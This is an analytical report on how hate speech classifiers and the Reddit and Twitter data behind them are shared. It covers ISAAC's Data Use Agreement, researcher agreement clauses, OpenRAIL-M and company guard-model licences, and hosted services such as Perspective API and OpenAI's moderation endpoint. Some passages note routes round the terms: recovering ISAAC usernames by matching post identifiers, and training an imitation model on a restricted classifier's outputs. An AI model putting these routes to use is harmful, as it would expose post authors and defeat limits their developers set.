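The ISAAC research corpus has much more elaborate terms. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (Hemmatian, Hadjarab et al., 2026) describes more than 527 million Reddit posts from 2007 to 2023 about race, sexuality, age, ability, body weight and skin tone. The team also released classifiers that detect, for example, whether a post is relevant to one of these topics or frames its content in moral terms. None of these classifiers scores posts for hate, but ISAAC's developers faced the same choices as developers of hate speech classifiers, because they had sensitive posts by real people and a model that could help someone monitor them.

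The corpus's Data Use Agreement, written with lawyers from the University of Illinois Urbana–Champaign, limits access to non-commercial academic research. It forbids using the data to train generative AI, to try to identify Reddit users, or to harm, discriminate against or surveil individuals or groups. People must get the data through official channels, so each new user should see the terms.

On the university-run website, a user registers with an email address and has to scroll through the full agreement before accepting it. The server records the time and which version the user accepted. Without this record, a user accused of breaking a rule could argue that the team added the rule after the user downloaded the data. The paper cites the version dated 2 August 2026.

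Researchers can also load the corpus through a Python package, which shows them the agreement before they first access any data and again whenever the text changes. The paper is inconsistent about how the package records acceptances. One appendix describes a server-side record with the user's email address, while another describes a record on the user's own computer, with "best-effort" updates to the server. If the second description is correct, the team might have no copy of some acceptances.

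A third route is a gated copy on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's access report gives the date of each request but not the version of the terms, so a developer would have to check the date against the page's change history to see which terms a user accepted. After changing the terms, the developer could reset every approved request to get fresh consent. Neither this reset nor ISAAC's repeat prompt affects someone who already has the files and doesn't return for more.

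The agreement matters because the technical protection is incomplete. The team replaced usernames with random identifiers but kept Reddit's post identifiers so that researchers could reconstruct conversations. Someone with a separate archive of Reddit could match those post identifiers and recover the usernames. Hemmatian and colleagues write that "we do not claim that re-identification is technically prevented", and they rely on the ban to discourage it.

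One research team set different access terms for its models according to what each could do. Most of the classifiers, including those for relevance and moral language, are free to download under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use. Access is restricted for a model that estimates where Reddit users live from their words, the forums they post in and the hours when they are active. Researchers who want this model must email the team and accept a separate Model Use Agreement, which bars surveillance, profiling and attempts to identify people.

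The location model can only place someone in a US state or a broad world region. For users who never mention where they live, its state labels are right about 52% of the time. That is poor evidence about any one person, but it could help someone sort millions of accounts. The team published the scripts for training such a model but withheld its labelled data, so a skilled group with its own data could build a replacement.

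ISAAC's terms of use are confusing. The paper states that the Data Use Agreement governs all use of the data, tools and scripts, but it also lists the code under the permissive MIT licence and most models under Creative Commons. The listed licence would let a company use the moral language classifier, but the agreement appears to forbid it. The list of licences is more specific and probably reflects what the team intended, but the terms should make that clear.

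### What a researcher agreement contains

Short agreements often leave out some of the parts in this table. The middle column gives typical requirements for a classifier or the posts used to train it.

| Part | Typical requirement | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people | Named researchers at a recognised institution | Access by people the developer knows nothing about |
| Purpose | A described project, with some uses forbidden | Reuse for surveillance, hiring or commercial moderation |
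| Redistribution | No copies for anyone else | Use by people who never accepted the terms |
| Re-identification | No attempts to find out who wrote a post | Harassment or punishment of the writers |
| Security | Controlled storage and few copies | Theft and accidental leaks |
| Derivative models | The same terms for altered versions, or no release without permission | Escape from the terms by fine-tuning the model and releasing the result |
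| Publication | Citation of the source and no identifying quotations | Uncredited use, and examples that lead readers to a post's author |
| Deletion | Erasure of all copies when the project ends | Forgotten copies that outlast the project |
| Termination | Loss of permission after a breach | Continued use by someone who broke the terms |

Often only the researcher signs the agreement. ISAAC's users accept its terms individually, and users of ICPSR, a large archive of social science data at the University of Michigan, accept its *Terms of Use* by clicking an "I Agree" button. A negotiated contract can set narrower terms. Illinois Valley Community College's *Data Use Agreement for Limited Data Sets*, a template for a contract between the college and a researcher, limits access to a particular research project and to the data fields that the parties specify.

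An institution's signature generally protects the developer more than an individual researcher's does. A university can discipline a researcher, provide secure storage, and take responsibility for the files when a student leaves. At many universities only an authorised office can sign contracts, so a student who clicks "I Agree" probably binds nobody else. But the office may take weeks or months to approve the contract. That delay might be reasonable for a large collection of hateful posts with their authors' names, but harder to justify for a classifier when comparable ones are free to download.

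A purpose clause that permits "research only" might not exclude an immigration agency's screening of visa applicants, since the agency could describe the screening as research. The World Bank's terms for survey data are more exact and also rule out "investigations into specific individuals or organizations". A similar clause for a classifier could forbid using its scores to make decisions about an identifiable person. ISAAC's ban on surveilling groups is broader, and might worry a researcher who wanted to follow an extremist community over several years. An agreement with such a ban should specify whether it allows these studies.

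Restrictions on copying can make it harder for other researchers to check results. LAPOP, a survey research group at Vanderbilt University, forbids users to distribute full datasets but lets authors post partial ones so that others can replicate their work. A classifier can't be shared in part, because part of the weights is useless on its own. Its users could instead publish their scores, the threshold, and the exact model version. Others could then check the calculations but would need access to the classifier to reproduce the scores.

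Strict security rules also make more sense for datasets of posts than for classifiers. A stolen set of posts with usernames could do lasting harm to the people who wrote them, while a thief gains little from stealing an ordinary hate speech classifier. A developer could still reasonably ask users to keep a restricted model off shared drives, because the weights of a small classifier fit easily on a memory stick.

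Re-identification clauses usually forbid deliberate attempts to identify people, as ICPSR's does. The World Bank's terms also forbid any use of an identity that a researcher discovers by accident. Meisenbacher and colleagues give some reason to include such a clause with a classifier. They worry that hate speech detection could "partially devolve into a re-identification tool", but in their tests plain BERT revealed about as much about authorship as the hate speech classifiers did. The clause is therefore much more useful for a model designed to infer personal details, such as ISAAC's location model.

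Clauses on derivative models have to define what counts as a derivative. A fine-tuned copy is the obvious case, but a user could also run a restricted classifier over a million posts and train a new model on the resulting scores. The new model would imitate the restricted one without containing any of its weights. If the agreement covers only altered copies, the user could probably release the imitation freely. If it covers every output, it would also restrict the scores that researchers need to publish.

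A publication clause is worth reading carefully before signing. A citation requirement is harmless, and a ban on quoting posts word for word helps keep people from finding the writers through a search engine. Letting the developer approve papers in advance would be much worse, since it could block the studies of errors and bias that outsiders most need to do.

A researcher whose agreement is terminated usually has to delete the files. AI2's *ImpACT License High Risk* is a licence rather than a researcher agreement, but it shows how detailed these terms can be. A user who breaks its rules has 30 days to fix the breach. If AI2 then terminates the licence because of a forbidden use, it may publish a notice of the termination, and the user must stop using the material and delete it. The publicity could worry a university more than losing the model, particularly since the developer can rarely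 confirm that someone has deleted every copy.

### Terms inherited from training data

Classifier developers often use someone else's data and may have accepted terms that limit what they can release. These limits often come from platform rules. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) could not include the text of the tweets it studied because Twitter's terms forbade publishing it. The research team released the code for training their classifiers and data derived from the tweets, and offered the originals to anyone who made a reasonable request and signed a data protection agreement. Outsiders could therefore read how the team trained a classifier but needed the team's permission to repeat the training with the same tweets.

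A ban on publishing posts doesn't necessarily apply to a classifier trained on them, because the weights are numbers, not a collection of posts. Hemmatian and colleagues made their relevance classifiers free to download but kept the Reddit posts used to train them under the Data Use Agreement. But the team could set its own terms for the corpus, so this doesn't show that an outside researcher could release a classifier trained on it.

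Suppose a university lab trains a hate speech classifier on ISAAC's posts for a non-commercial purpose, as the agreement requires. If the lab then releases the classifier under a licence that allows commercial use, a company could benefit from data it was not allowed to use directly. Whether this would break the agreement depends on how its terms treat trained models. A cautious lab would ask the ISAAC team first or restrict the classifier to non-commercial use.

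The ban on training generative AI may cover some types of classifier and not others. A small BERT model that returns only a label is not generative in the usual sense, but a guard model that writes out its reasoning is. Fine-tuning such a guard model on the posts would probably break the rule, even if the lab used it only to detect hate speech. Some guard models fall in between, because developers build them from generative language models but use them only to produce a score. As more developers switch from small classifiers to guard models, bans like this could rule out datasets they might once have used.

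Deletion clauses are hard to apply to a trained model. If a dataset's terms require users to erase certain posts, a lab can delete them from its files in minutes, but it can't easily remove what the classifier learned from them. Retraining without the posts would fix later versions but not the copies people already have, which is a good reason to decide how to handle deletions before releasing the model.

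Some researchers share their annotations without the posts themselves. Velutharambath and Wührl, who labelled Reddit posts about medical conditions, distribute their annotations with scripts that retrieve the posts, and forbid users to identify individuals. Providing scripts keeps sensitive text out of the download, but it works only while the posts remain available and the platform allows people to collect them.

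Platforms have become less willing to let researchers collect posts, which makes an unreleased classifier difficult to replace. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen, 2026) discusses a 2022 model that classified replies to hateful tweets. Its developers never released it, and others cannot easily retrain it because X, formerly Twitter, now restricts the interface through which researchers collected tweets. Dencker and colleagues trained their own classifiers on English and Danish comments from Twitter, Reddit and Gab. Because the data came from social media, they used gated access on Hugging Face, which lets other researchers request access.

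## Licences and acceptable-use policies for downloadable classifiers

Unlike a researcher agreement, which binds people one at a time, a licence offers the same terms to everyone who obtains a copy of a classifier, so the developer can restrict its use without reviewing requests. Some hate speech classifiers have licences that forbid no purpose, and others come with a dozen or more forbidden uses. Many have no licence, which legally gives users less permission than even the strictest list of forbidden uses.

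### How a licence attaches conditions to weights

Copyright lets the owner of a work control who may copy, alter and distribute it. A licence is the owner's permission to do these things, and it can carry conditions. A user who breaks a condition is not covered by the licence, so the owner can claim that the copying infringes copyright. This assumes that copyright covers model weights and that a court would uphold the condition, and neither is certain.

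The MIT licence grants permission on one small condition, that anyone who passes on a copy keep the copyright and licence notice with it. Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) use conditions to forbid certain uses. The licence that BigCode, an open research project, wrote for its code-generating models explicitly makes obeying the attached list of restrictions "a condition to the grants".

BigScience (2022), the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, wrote OpenRAIL-M, a licence that developers can apply to any machine learning model, including a hate speech classifier. It lets anyone copy, alter and distribute the model, but an attachment forbids 13 uses, ranging from exploiting minors to giving medical advice. Anyone who passes on the model must include those restrictions in their agreement with the next user as "an enforceable provision" and provide a copy of the licence. Running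 the classifier as a hosted service also counts as passing it on, so a company that sells scores from it must bind its customers to the same restrictions.

These duties extend to derivative models. *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, which explains the licence text, notes that the maker of a derivative can choose any other licence that contains the use restrictions. The definition of a derivative also covers a model trained on the original's outputs to imitate it. In practice, derivatives often lose these terms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that when a derivative of a model under Google's Gemma licence has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts use.

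It is less clear who could act on a breach further down the chain. Suppose a university releases a classifier under OpenRAIL-M, a company fine-tunes and sells it, and an employer uses that version to reject job applicants. The lawyer Mitchell (2023) worked through a similar chain in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* and could not tell from the licence text whether the original developer could sue the final user, whether the company in the middle had to, or whether the person harmed could. The licence requires the company to make the restrictions enforceable but does not clearly require it to enforce them.

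### The terms now in force

The MIT licence on IMSyPP's English classifier allows use for any purpose, so only general laws, such as those on privacy and discrimination, limit how people may use it.

Koala AI gives *HateSpeechDetector*, its English classifier for moderation, the licence tag "openrail" and states on the model card that anyone who accesses or uses the model accepts the licence. Several licences share that name, and their restrictions differ. According to the Responsible AI Licences initiative's *FAQ*, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, a version for image generators, omits two of BigScience's restrictions, on undisclosed machine-generated content and on impersonation. The model card for Unggi's *hate_speech_bert* contains only the tag, so users can tell that some purposes are prohibited, but not which list of restrictions applies.

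Meta is much stricter about who may use its guard model, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, which covers 14 categories of harm, including hate. To download it from its model page, people must give their legal name, date of birth and organisation and accept the Llama 4 Community License. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 need a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. The licence also incorporates the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which withholds rights to multimodal models from individuals living and companies based in the European Union. This exclusion appears to cover Llama Guard 4, because it judges images as well as text.

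Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* narrows the exclusion somewhat by allowing an employee in the EU to use such a model for work at a company based elsewhere, and people in the EU to use products that contain one. A European university may not count as a "company", but a researcher who lives in the EU has no rights under the licence as an individual.

The *ShieldGemma model card* requires users to log in and accept Google's licence, and approval is immediate. The *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified in April 2026, apply "regardless of the source" of the copy, so on paper they also bind people who get the model elsewhere. The forbidden uses are listed in a separate document, the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, which Google reserves the right to update. A user could therefore download ShieldGemma for a permitted purpose that Google later forbids. BigScience's list of forbidden uses is part of its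 licence, which has no clause that lets anyone add to the list later.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has the loosest terms of the three guard models. The page for *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* gives the licence as Apache 2.0, and OpenAI announced that anyone could use, modify and deploy the models freely. But the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* adds that they are also subject to a "gpt-oss usage policy". Apache 2.0 does not restrict what the models are used for or require people to pass on a separate policy, so someone who gets the model from a third party might never learn that the policy exists. OpenAI also says the models are intended for safety work and recommends, but does not require, using its general models for anything else.

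| Model and terms | Who may use it | What the terms forbid | Whether terms pass to derivatives | Whether the developer may terminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMSyPP's English classifier (MIT) | Anyone | No purposes | Only the copyright and licence notice | No termination clause |
| Any classifier under BigScience's OpenRAIL-M | Anyone | 13 uses, including discrimination, law enforcement and fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights | Yes, including to models trained to imitate it | No clause ends the copyright licence after a breach, but the developer may restrict use that breaks the terms |
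| Llama Guard 4 (Llama 4 Community License) | Anyone except the largest platforms and, apparently, people and companies based in the EU | A long list, including discrimination in jobs, credit and housing | Yes for altered versions; a model trained on its outputs must have a name that starts with "Llama" | Yes, after any breach; the user must delete the model |
| ShieldGemma (Gemma Terms of Use) | Anyone who can legally accept the terms | A long list, including tracking people without their consent | Yes, including to models trained to imitate it | Yes, after any breach; the user must delete the model and its derivatives |
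| gpt-oss-safeguard (Apache 2.0 and a usage policy) | Anyone | No purposes under Apache 2.0; the usage policy applies separately | Only the licence text and notices | Not the copyright licence; patent rights end if the user sues over patents |

The clearest legal difference between the company terms and OpenRAIL-M is that only the company terms include a right to terminate. BigScience made OpenRAIL-M's copyright licence irrevocable but "subject to" the other terms, so a developer could still argue that it never licensed a forbidden use. Under OpenRAIL-M, the developer also reserves a right to restrict such use remotely, but this has little effect on a classifier that runs on the user's own computer.

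Licence terms depend on the model's version as well as the company that released it. According to Meta, its Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences barred people from training other AI models on the outputs, whereas licences from Llama 3.1 onwards allow it under the naming rule in the table. Researchers train on outputs when they label posts with a guard model and use the labels to train a small classifier, so their rights depend on which licence came with the guard model. Google has also changed its licensing, and Gemma 4 has its own licence. A guard model built on Gemma 4 could have quite different terms from ShieldGemma, which Google built on Gemma 2.

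### When a model has no licence

When a model has no licence, the rights holder keeps full copyright by default, as Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Don't Trust the Label*. A user might argue that a developer who posts a model for public download must intend people to run it. That argument is much weaker for a company that wants to sell a product containing the model, or a researcher who wants to publish a fine-tuned version. Jewitt and colleagues report that 65.0% of models on Hugging Face have no recognisable licence tag.

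The model card for HateBERT, a version of BERT that its developers trained further on abusive posts, originally gave no licence terms. A user called jivetij pointed this out in *Request to add license file* and asked which licence applied. The developers added one for HateBERT's weights. They explained that a different licence covered their fine-tuned models and data, and directed the user to a separate repository for it.

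In *Missing license*, a user called jes-so asked the developer of the ToxiGen classifier, which is HateBERT fine-tuned on the ToxiGen dataset, to add a licence. The user noted that Microsoft's ToxiGen repository uses MIT, but nobody had replied on the page by June 2026. Assuming that MIT also covers the classifier would be risky, because the repository and the weights are separate releases and HateBERT's own terms may also apply. In a third case, cemigo (2022) asked Cardiff NLP in *What's the license* which licence applied to one of its hate speech classifiers, and still had no reply in February 2025.

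Users often ask developers to add a licence to a model. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 171 licence discussions from Hugging Face model pages, and in 89 of them someone asked the developer to add one. Half of the 171 were still open when the researchers collected them. Of the 86 closed discussions, 51 closed within a day and only seven took more than 30 days. A user who has waited a month will probably never get an answer, and may want to look for another model or write to the developer directly.

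### One clause and four users

Clause (i) of OpenRAIL-M is a good test of how far a licence's wording can settle which uses of a hate speech classifier are allowed. It forbids any use that is intended to discriminate against or harm individuals or groups, or has that effect, because of their "online or offline social behavior" or their known or predicted personal characteristics.

A university researcher might use a classifier to score two million replies to politicians and publish the share that is hateful. The clause permits this study because nobody suffers for what they wrote. It might not permit her to also publish the names of the 100 most hateful accounts. If other people then harassed the account holders, that harm would arguably be an effect of her use, and the clause covers effects as well as intentions.

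A forum moderator reads the posts that a hate speech classifier flags, deletes the hateful ones and bans repeat offenders. This is an ordinary use of the classifier, but the clause does not clearly allow it. A ban is a response to someone's online behaviour, and the banned person might well call it harm. Most readers would infer from the tool's purpose that the licence allows moderation, since the clause has no exception for enforcing a forum's rules.

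A police hate crime unit might use the classifier to search public posts for threats against a mosque and pass the authors' names to investigators. An arrest harms someone far more than a ban does, but the police could argue that the drafters did not mean to count lawful arrests as harm. Clause (m) would be harder to argue against because it forbids generating information for use in law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes. Predicting that someone will commit a crime is only an example of what it covers. The licence therefore appears to bar the unit from using the classifier, even to protect the targets of hate speech.

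A ministry might run the classifier on posts about the government, set the threshold so low that harsh criticism counts as hateful, and order platforms to delete every post the classifier flags. A developer who chose OpenRAIL-M would probably want to stop this user above all. Clause (i) applies if deleting a post harms its author. But a forum moderator also deletes posts because of what people wrote, and the clause does not distinguish between a ministry and a forum, or between criticism and hate. If "harming" covers the ministry's deletions, it may also cover the moderator's.

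The developer's best argument against the ministry would rest on the word "discriminating", since the ministry removes its critics' posts and presumably leaves up equally harsh posts by its supporters. The developer would need evidence of this uneven treatment. OpenRAIL-M also requires lawful use, but that requirement does not help the developer where the government wrote the law. If the ministry sent its critics' names to prosecutors, clause (m) would apply much as it does to the police.

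The company policies would treat these users differently. Meta's discrimination clause covers employment, credit, housing and other essential goods and services, so it probably applies to none of the four. Another clause forbids collecting sensitive information about individuals without a legal right to do so, but a police force or ministry may well have that right. Meta also invites government agencies to request permission for uses that its terms prohibit.

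Google's policy, as reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of licence texts, forbids "Tracking or monitoring people without their consent". A forum's members probably agreed to moderation when they signed up, but a researcher who follows extremist accounts for a year usually doesn't have their owners' consent. The clause might therefore prohibit the research but allow the moderation. However, the clause appears in a list of harmful content that users must not generate, so it may not apply to someone who uses ShieldGemma only to score posts.

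A developer who wants to allow moderation and research but forbid censorship should probably not rely on a general word such as "harm". The terms could expressly permit a site's operator to moderate posts with human review, and forbid public authorities from using the classifier's scores to remove or punish political speech. Someone would still have to decide what counts as political speech, but the moderator would no longer depend on a generous reading of the terms.

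### The dispute over limits on purpose

Supporters of use restrictions want developers to have legal grounds to object when someone uses their work to do harm. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed using licences, alongside legislation, to turn ethical guidelines into "legally enforceable" terms. A developer who learns that a government is using the classifier to track critics of the government can at least argue that this breaches OpenRAIL-M, whereas under an MIT licence the developer can complain in public but cannot claim a breach.

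According to McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, developers without money for lawyers often had to choose between releasing a model with no restrictions and not releasing it at all. A ready-made licence gives them a third option. One of the four developers they interviewed described licensing as "not our expertise". They also argue that legislators act slowly and cannot easily write rules for the weaknesses of one model. For example, a translation system that makes many errors may be fine for casual use but dangerous for medical documents. By the same reasoning, the developer of a hate speech classifier tested only in German could forbid its use for automatic deletion in Arabic.

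Open-source advocates object to use restrictions in principle. They hold that free software must give people four freedoms: to run it for any purpose, study it, share it and distribute altered versions. A list of forbidden purposes contradicts the first freedom, however reasonable each item may be. In a later paper, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) support the clauses but accept that the contradiction is obvious. A classifier under OpenRAIL-M is therefore not open source in the advocates' sense. According to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), there is still no consensus on how open-source principles apply to model weights.

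The objection is also practical. When the hacker group Hacktivismo wrote a software licence that forbade human rights violations, the Free Software Foundation argued that the restrictions would not prevent abuse and would make the software legally incompatible with other licences. A developer's blanket ban can also exclude people who are trying to prevent hate crimes, as the police example above shows. Unfamiliar terms may also leave users unsure of their rights. Wang and colleagues found that questions about what a licence allowed made up 21.1% of the licence discussions on language model pages, compared with 3.6% for open-source software. Those figures include models under ordinary open-source licences, so use restrictions may explain only part of the gap.

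Mitchell, by contrast, thinks OpenRAIL-M does too little to prevent abuse, and calls it "more acknowledgment than battle cry". He thinks a serious attempt would require downstream developers to enforce the restrictions and report suspected violations, and would let victims of misuse enforce the terms. These changes would put a person wrongly flagged by an employer's classifier in a much stronger position, but they would also give a small company that fine-tuned the model legal duties it might not be able to afford.

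Some developers have changed their minds about use restrictions. McDuff and colleagues (2025) report that the Chinese company DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 language model but released the later R1 under the MIT licence. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, went from a restricted licence to an open-source one and back. AI2 removed the restrictions from Dolma, a training dataset, which allowed it to release the language models trained on that data under Apache 2.0.

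### How many models have use restrictions

RAILs spread quickly on Hugging Face and then became less common. A 2024 study by McDuff and colleagues found that RAILs covered 1% of licensed models in September 2022, 10% in January 2023 and 24% in January 2024. Much of this growth came from image generators, the most common type of model under these licences, after Stable Diffusion adopted one.

By 2025 the share of models under RAILs had fallen to 12.1%, while open-source licences had 61.5%, according to the later paper by McDuff and colleagues. The number of models under RAILs rose from 41,700 to roughly 79,000, but the total number of licensed models grew much faster. The 2025 figure also appears to include company licences with use restrictions, such as Meta's, which the earlier study counted separately, so the share of RAILs alone probably fell further than these figures suggest.

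*Economies of Open Intelligence* examined the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found a similar decline in downloads. Models with acceptable-use policies in their licences accounted for 14.5% of downloads in 2023 and 9.7% in both 2024 and the first eight months of 2025. Models with no documented licence accounted for 31.2% in the same part of 2025. None of these counts separates out hate speech classifiers.

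Some smaller developers still want use restrictions. In March 2024 McDuff and colleagues launched a free website where developers can build a RAIL by adding up to 15 optional restrictions to ten standard ones. By May 2025 people had used it to create 308 licences, most often choosing the research-only version.

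## Classifiers offered only as a hosted service

A provider that keeps a classifier's weights on its own servers handles every request, so it can limit how much each user sends, read the content, refuse further requests and replace the model for everyone at once. A developer who releases the weights under a licence has to trust users to follow the licence's terms.

Google's Perspective API is the best-known example. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 and has kept it free. By 2021 it was processing 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw. The API returns a toxicity score and several narrower scores, of which "identity attack" comes closest to hate speech. Google will close the service on December 31, 2026.

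### How people got access to Perspective

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes Perspective as free "for accepted clients", and Hartmann and colleagues call the criteria for acceptance opaque. Google's *Get started with Perspective API* makes acceptance look close to a formality. Under its instructions, applicants set up a project in Google's cloud console and requested access, and a confirmation email was supposed to arrive within an hour. They then switched on the service and generated a key, a string of characters that their software sent with each request.

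An hour leaves little time to research an applicant, so Google probably approved most requests automatically or after a quick look. Jigsaw's *A Guide to Help You Get Started with Perspective API* supports this, describing the service as "entirely self-service" and available to anyone. But without clear criteria, outsiders can't tell whether Google would have rejected a police force or a ministry.

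New users could send only a limited number of requests. In their replication of HateBench, Becker and colleagues kept to 60 a minute, which they describe as similar to the free limit. At that rate, with one post per request, screening a million posts takes about 12 days. Users who wanted a higher limit had to ask Jigsaw, and Google could refuse or attach extra terms. This was potentially a better check than the original application, because Google could by then examine the project's record of use. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives February 2026 as the cut-off for both access applications and requests for a higher limit.

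### What each control can detect

| Control | What the provider can learn or do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Account and key | Link each request to a project | Who is behind the project, if the details are false |
| Approval | Check what applicants say about themselves | A later change of purpose |
| Request quota | Notice and limit heavy use | Screening of a few individuals |
| Terms of service | Point to a rule when it acts | Harmful uses that the terms don't mention |
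| Logging | Read posts and look for patterns | What the user does with the scores |
| Suspension | Stop further requests | Use of another classifier instead |
| Changes to the model | Correct errors for all users | Thresholds that no longer suit the new model |

Quotas are better at slowing mass screening than at protecting any one person. At 60 requests a minute, an official could score a visa applicant's 100 posts in under two minutes.

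Logs contain much more information, but nobody could read them all. At its 2021 volume, Perspective received about 5,800 requests a second, so reading even one in a million would have meant reading about 500 a day. The text of those requests might not reveal misuse. A newspaper might send a comment about a minister to decide whether to publish it, and a ministry might send the same comment to decide whether to punish its author. As Rieder and Skop explain, the client decides what to do with a score, and Google would see much the same request in both cases.

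Google's terms allow it to inspect the client's website or app as part of its monitoring. This could work well for a newspaper's comment section, but an internal government tool would be much harder to inspect.

Intermediaries make it even harder to know who is using the classifier. Rieder and Skop describe Coral, a commenting system with nearly 50 publishers as customers, which can use Perspective to warn commenters and help moderators. If a company like this sent all its customers' comments under one key, the provider would see a single client.

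### What Google's terms forbid

Google's general API terms (2021) apply to Perspective and many unrelated services, which may explain why they mention air traffic control but not hate speech. Users must give accurate registration details and may not disguise their identity, offer a substantially identical service to others, or reverse engineer the software. They also may not use an API to "defame, abuse, harass, stalk, or threaten others".

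The terms do not mention surveillance, censorship or automated decisions about people. A ministry that used Perspective to find and delete its critics' posts might be breaking the rule against harassment, but it could argue that it was following its own country's law. The terms also have no equivalent of OpenRAIL-M's ban on generating information for law enforcement. Google evidently expects some government users, because the terms include separate provisions for US federal, state and local bodies.

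Google, however, can end a user's access "for any reason and at any time", so it could close the ministry's account without proving a breach or arguing over what counts as harassment. A developer relying on OpenRAIL-M would have to show that the ministry's use fell under one of the licence's restrictions. Google could also cut off legitimate users, and a researcher who published embarrassing findings about Perspective would have no contractual right to keep using it.

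Jigsaw's advice addresses the risks of a toxicity classifier more directly than the terms do. Rieder and Skop report that the model card lists two "uses to avoid": fully automated moderation and "character judgment", which means making scores part of a person's profile. Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, also advises against automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". A user who followed this advice would not use Perspective to screen visa applicants or reject job candidates.

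It is unclear whether the advice is binding. Google could argue that it is, because its terms incorporate "any applicable policies and guidelines", but a phrase such as "we do not recommend" normally leaves the choice to the user. Jigsaw also weakened the message in its publicity. In the 2021 announcement, it promoted FACEIT, a gaming platform that used toxicity scores to warn or ban players, who could then appeal to a human moderator. Jigsaw credited this system with a 20% reduction in toxic messages. Bans that a human reviews only on appeal are very close to the automated moderation that Jigsaw advised against.

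### What the provider learns from the posts

When a newspaper uses a hosted service, the provider receives every comment the newspaper wants scored and knows which project sent it. According to Google's technical specification for Perspective, a client may also send the article, the comment being answered, and identifiers that group requests by session or online community. This data may not include the writer's name, but details in a comment can identify its writer.

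The provider may receive comments that users never post. Rieder and Skop report that the Spanish newspaper El País used Perspective to warn people about a comment before they posted it. Someone who deleted a comment after seeing the warning might reasonably think nobody had received it, although the text had already gone to Google.

By default, Google may store comments for debugging. Its terms also give it a "perpetual, irrevocable, worldwide" licence to use submitted content to provide, secure and improve its services, subject to its privacy policies. The client must have the rights to grant this licence, including any it needs from its own users. Rieder and Skop observe that people who use the free service "pay" with their data.

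A client can set an option called "doNotStore", which makes Google delete the comment after returning the score. This is a sensible choice for a newspaper, but a government ministry could also choose it, and the deletion removes evidence that Google might need to investigate misuse.

Google handles this conflict differently for paid use of its general-purpose Gemini models. It logs requests for a limited period, solely to detect violations of its use policy, and customers who want no logs of their content must apply for approval. The provider of a hate speech classifier could similarly keep short-lived logs for most users and exempt those with a good reason to protect their writers.

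A provider can host a classifier without reusing what people send. Google says it uses text sent to its Cloud Natural Language service only to provide that service. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure AI Content Safety* states that the company's moderation service does not store texts or images in the model during detection, except for some customer-supplied material. Users with sensitive posts therefore have reason to compare providers' data terms as well as their accuracy.

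### OpenAI's moderation endpoint

OpenAI also offers its moderation classifier for free. Its *omni-moderation* page lists limits of 250 requests a minute and 5,000 a day for free accounts, and 5,000 a minute with no listed daily limit for the highest tier. OpenAI moves accounts to higher tiers automatically as they send more requests and spend more on its services, whereas Jigsaw required users to request a higher limit.

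OpenAI allows only approved organisations to use a separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse, according to its moderation guide. The company evidently can vet users when it thinks the risk justifies it, and has chosen not to do so for hate speech.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint has thirteen fixed categories, two of which cover hate and threatening hate. OpenAI defines hate by characteristics such as race, religion, disability and caste, and counts hateful content about other groups, such as chess players, as harassment. Users can't change these definitions, which limits misuse. A ministry could not tell the endpoint to flag criticism of the government, as it could with a guard model that accepts any policy, but it could set a low threshold for harassment to try to catch its critics. Perspective was more flexible because Jigsaw invited clients to develop custom scores. One of Jigsaw's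 experimental scores, trained on moderation decisions at the New York Times, was for "inflammatory" comments.

Fixed categories can also mislead people. The hate categories work only on text, so an image sent without text gets a hate score of 0. A moderator who didn't know this could take that score as evidence that a racist cartoon was harmless.

OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and warns that users may have to adjust their thresholds. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes a 2024 model, based on GPT-4o, that added image support and new categories. Users can avoid such changes by requesting a dated version, "omni-moderation-2024-09-26", instead of "omni-moderation-latest", as Becker and colleagues did. Perspective had no equivalent, and Becker and colleagues could not tell whether Google had changed its model since the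 original HateBench experiments. A provider can still retire a dated version, and OpenAI has already deprecated its older text-only model.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists de-identified real-world data and information from users among the sources of training examples, but does not specify whether these include posts sent to the free endpoint.

### Whether hosted classifiers work better

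Refusing someone access to a hosted classifier has little effect if they can download one that works just as well. HateBench compares hosted and downloadable classifiers on the same text. Shen and colleagues had six language models write about 34 identity groups, such as religious and ethnic groups. After removing refusals, they had 7,838 samples, of which human annotators labelled 3,641 hateful. The team then tested eight classifiers on these samples.

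The main measure was F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged samples that are hateful, with recall, the share of hateful samples that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

TweetHate, a model that anyone can download, had a precision of 0.892 and a recall of 0.808, which gives an F1 of 0.848 out of a possible 1. Shen and colleagues also calculated F1 for the harmless samples and averaged the two F1 scores, for an average of 0.864.

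In a study published in September 2026, Becker and colleagues reran the detectors on the same samples and also tested them on human-written posts.

| Detector | Access | Original F1 | F1 in the replication | Replication F1 on human-written posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | Download | 0.864 | 0.844 | 0.663 |
| OpenAI's older Moderation model | Hosted | 0.852 | 0.838 | Not reported |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | Hosted | Not tested | 0.838 | 0.520 |
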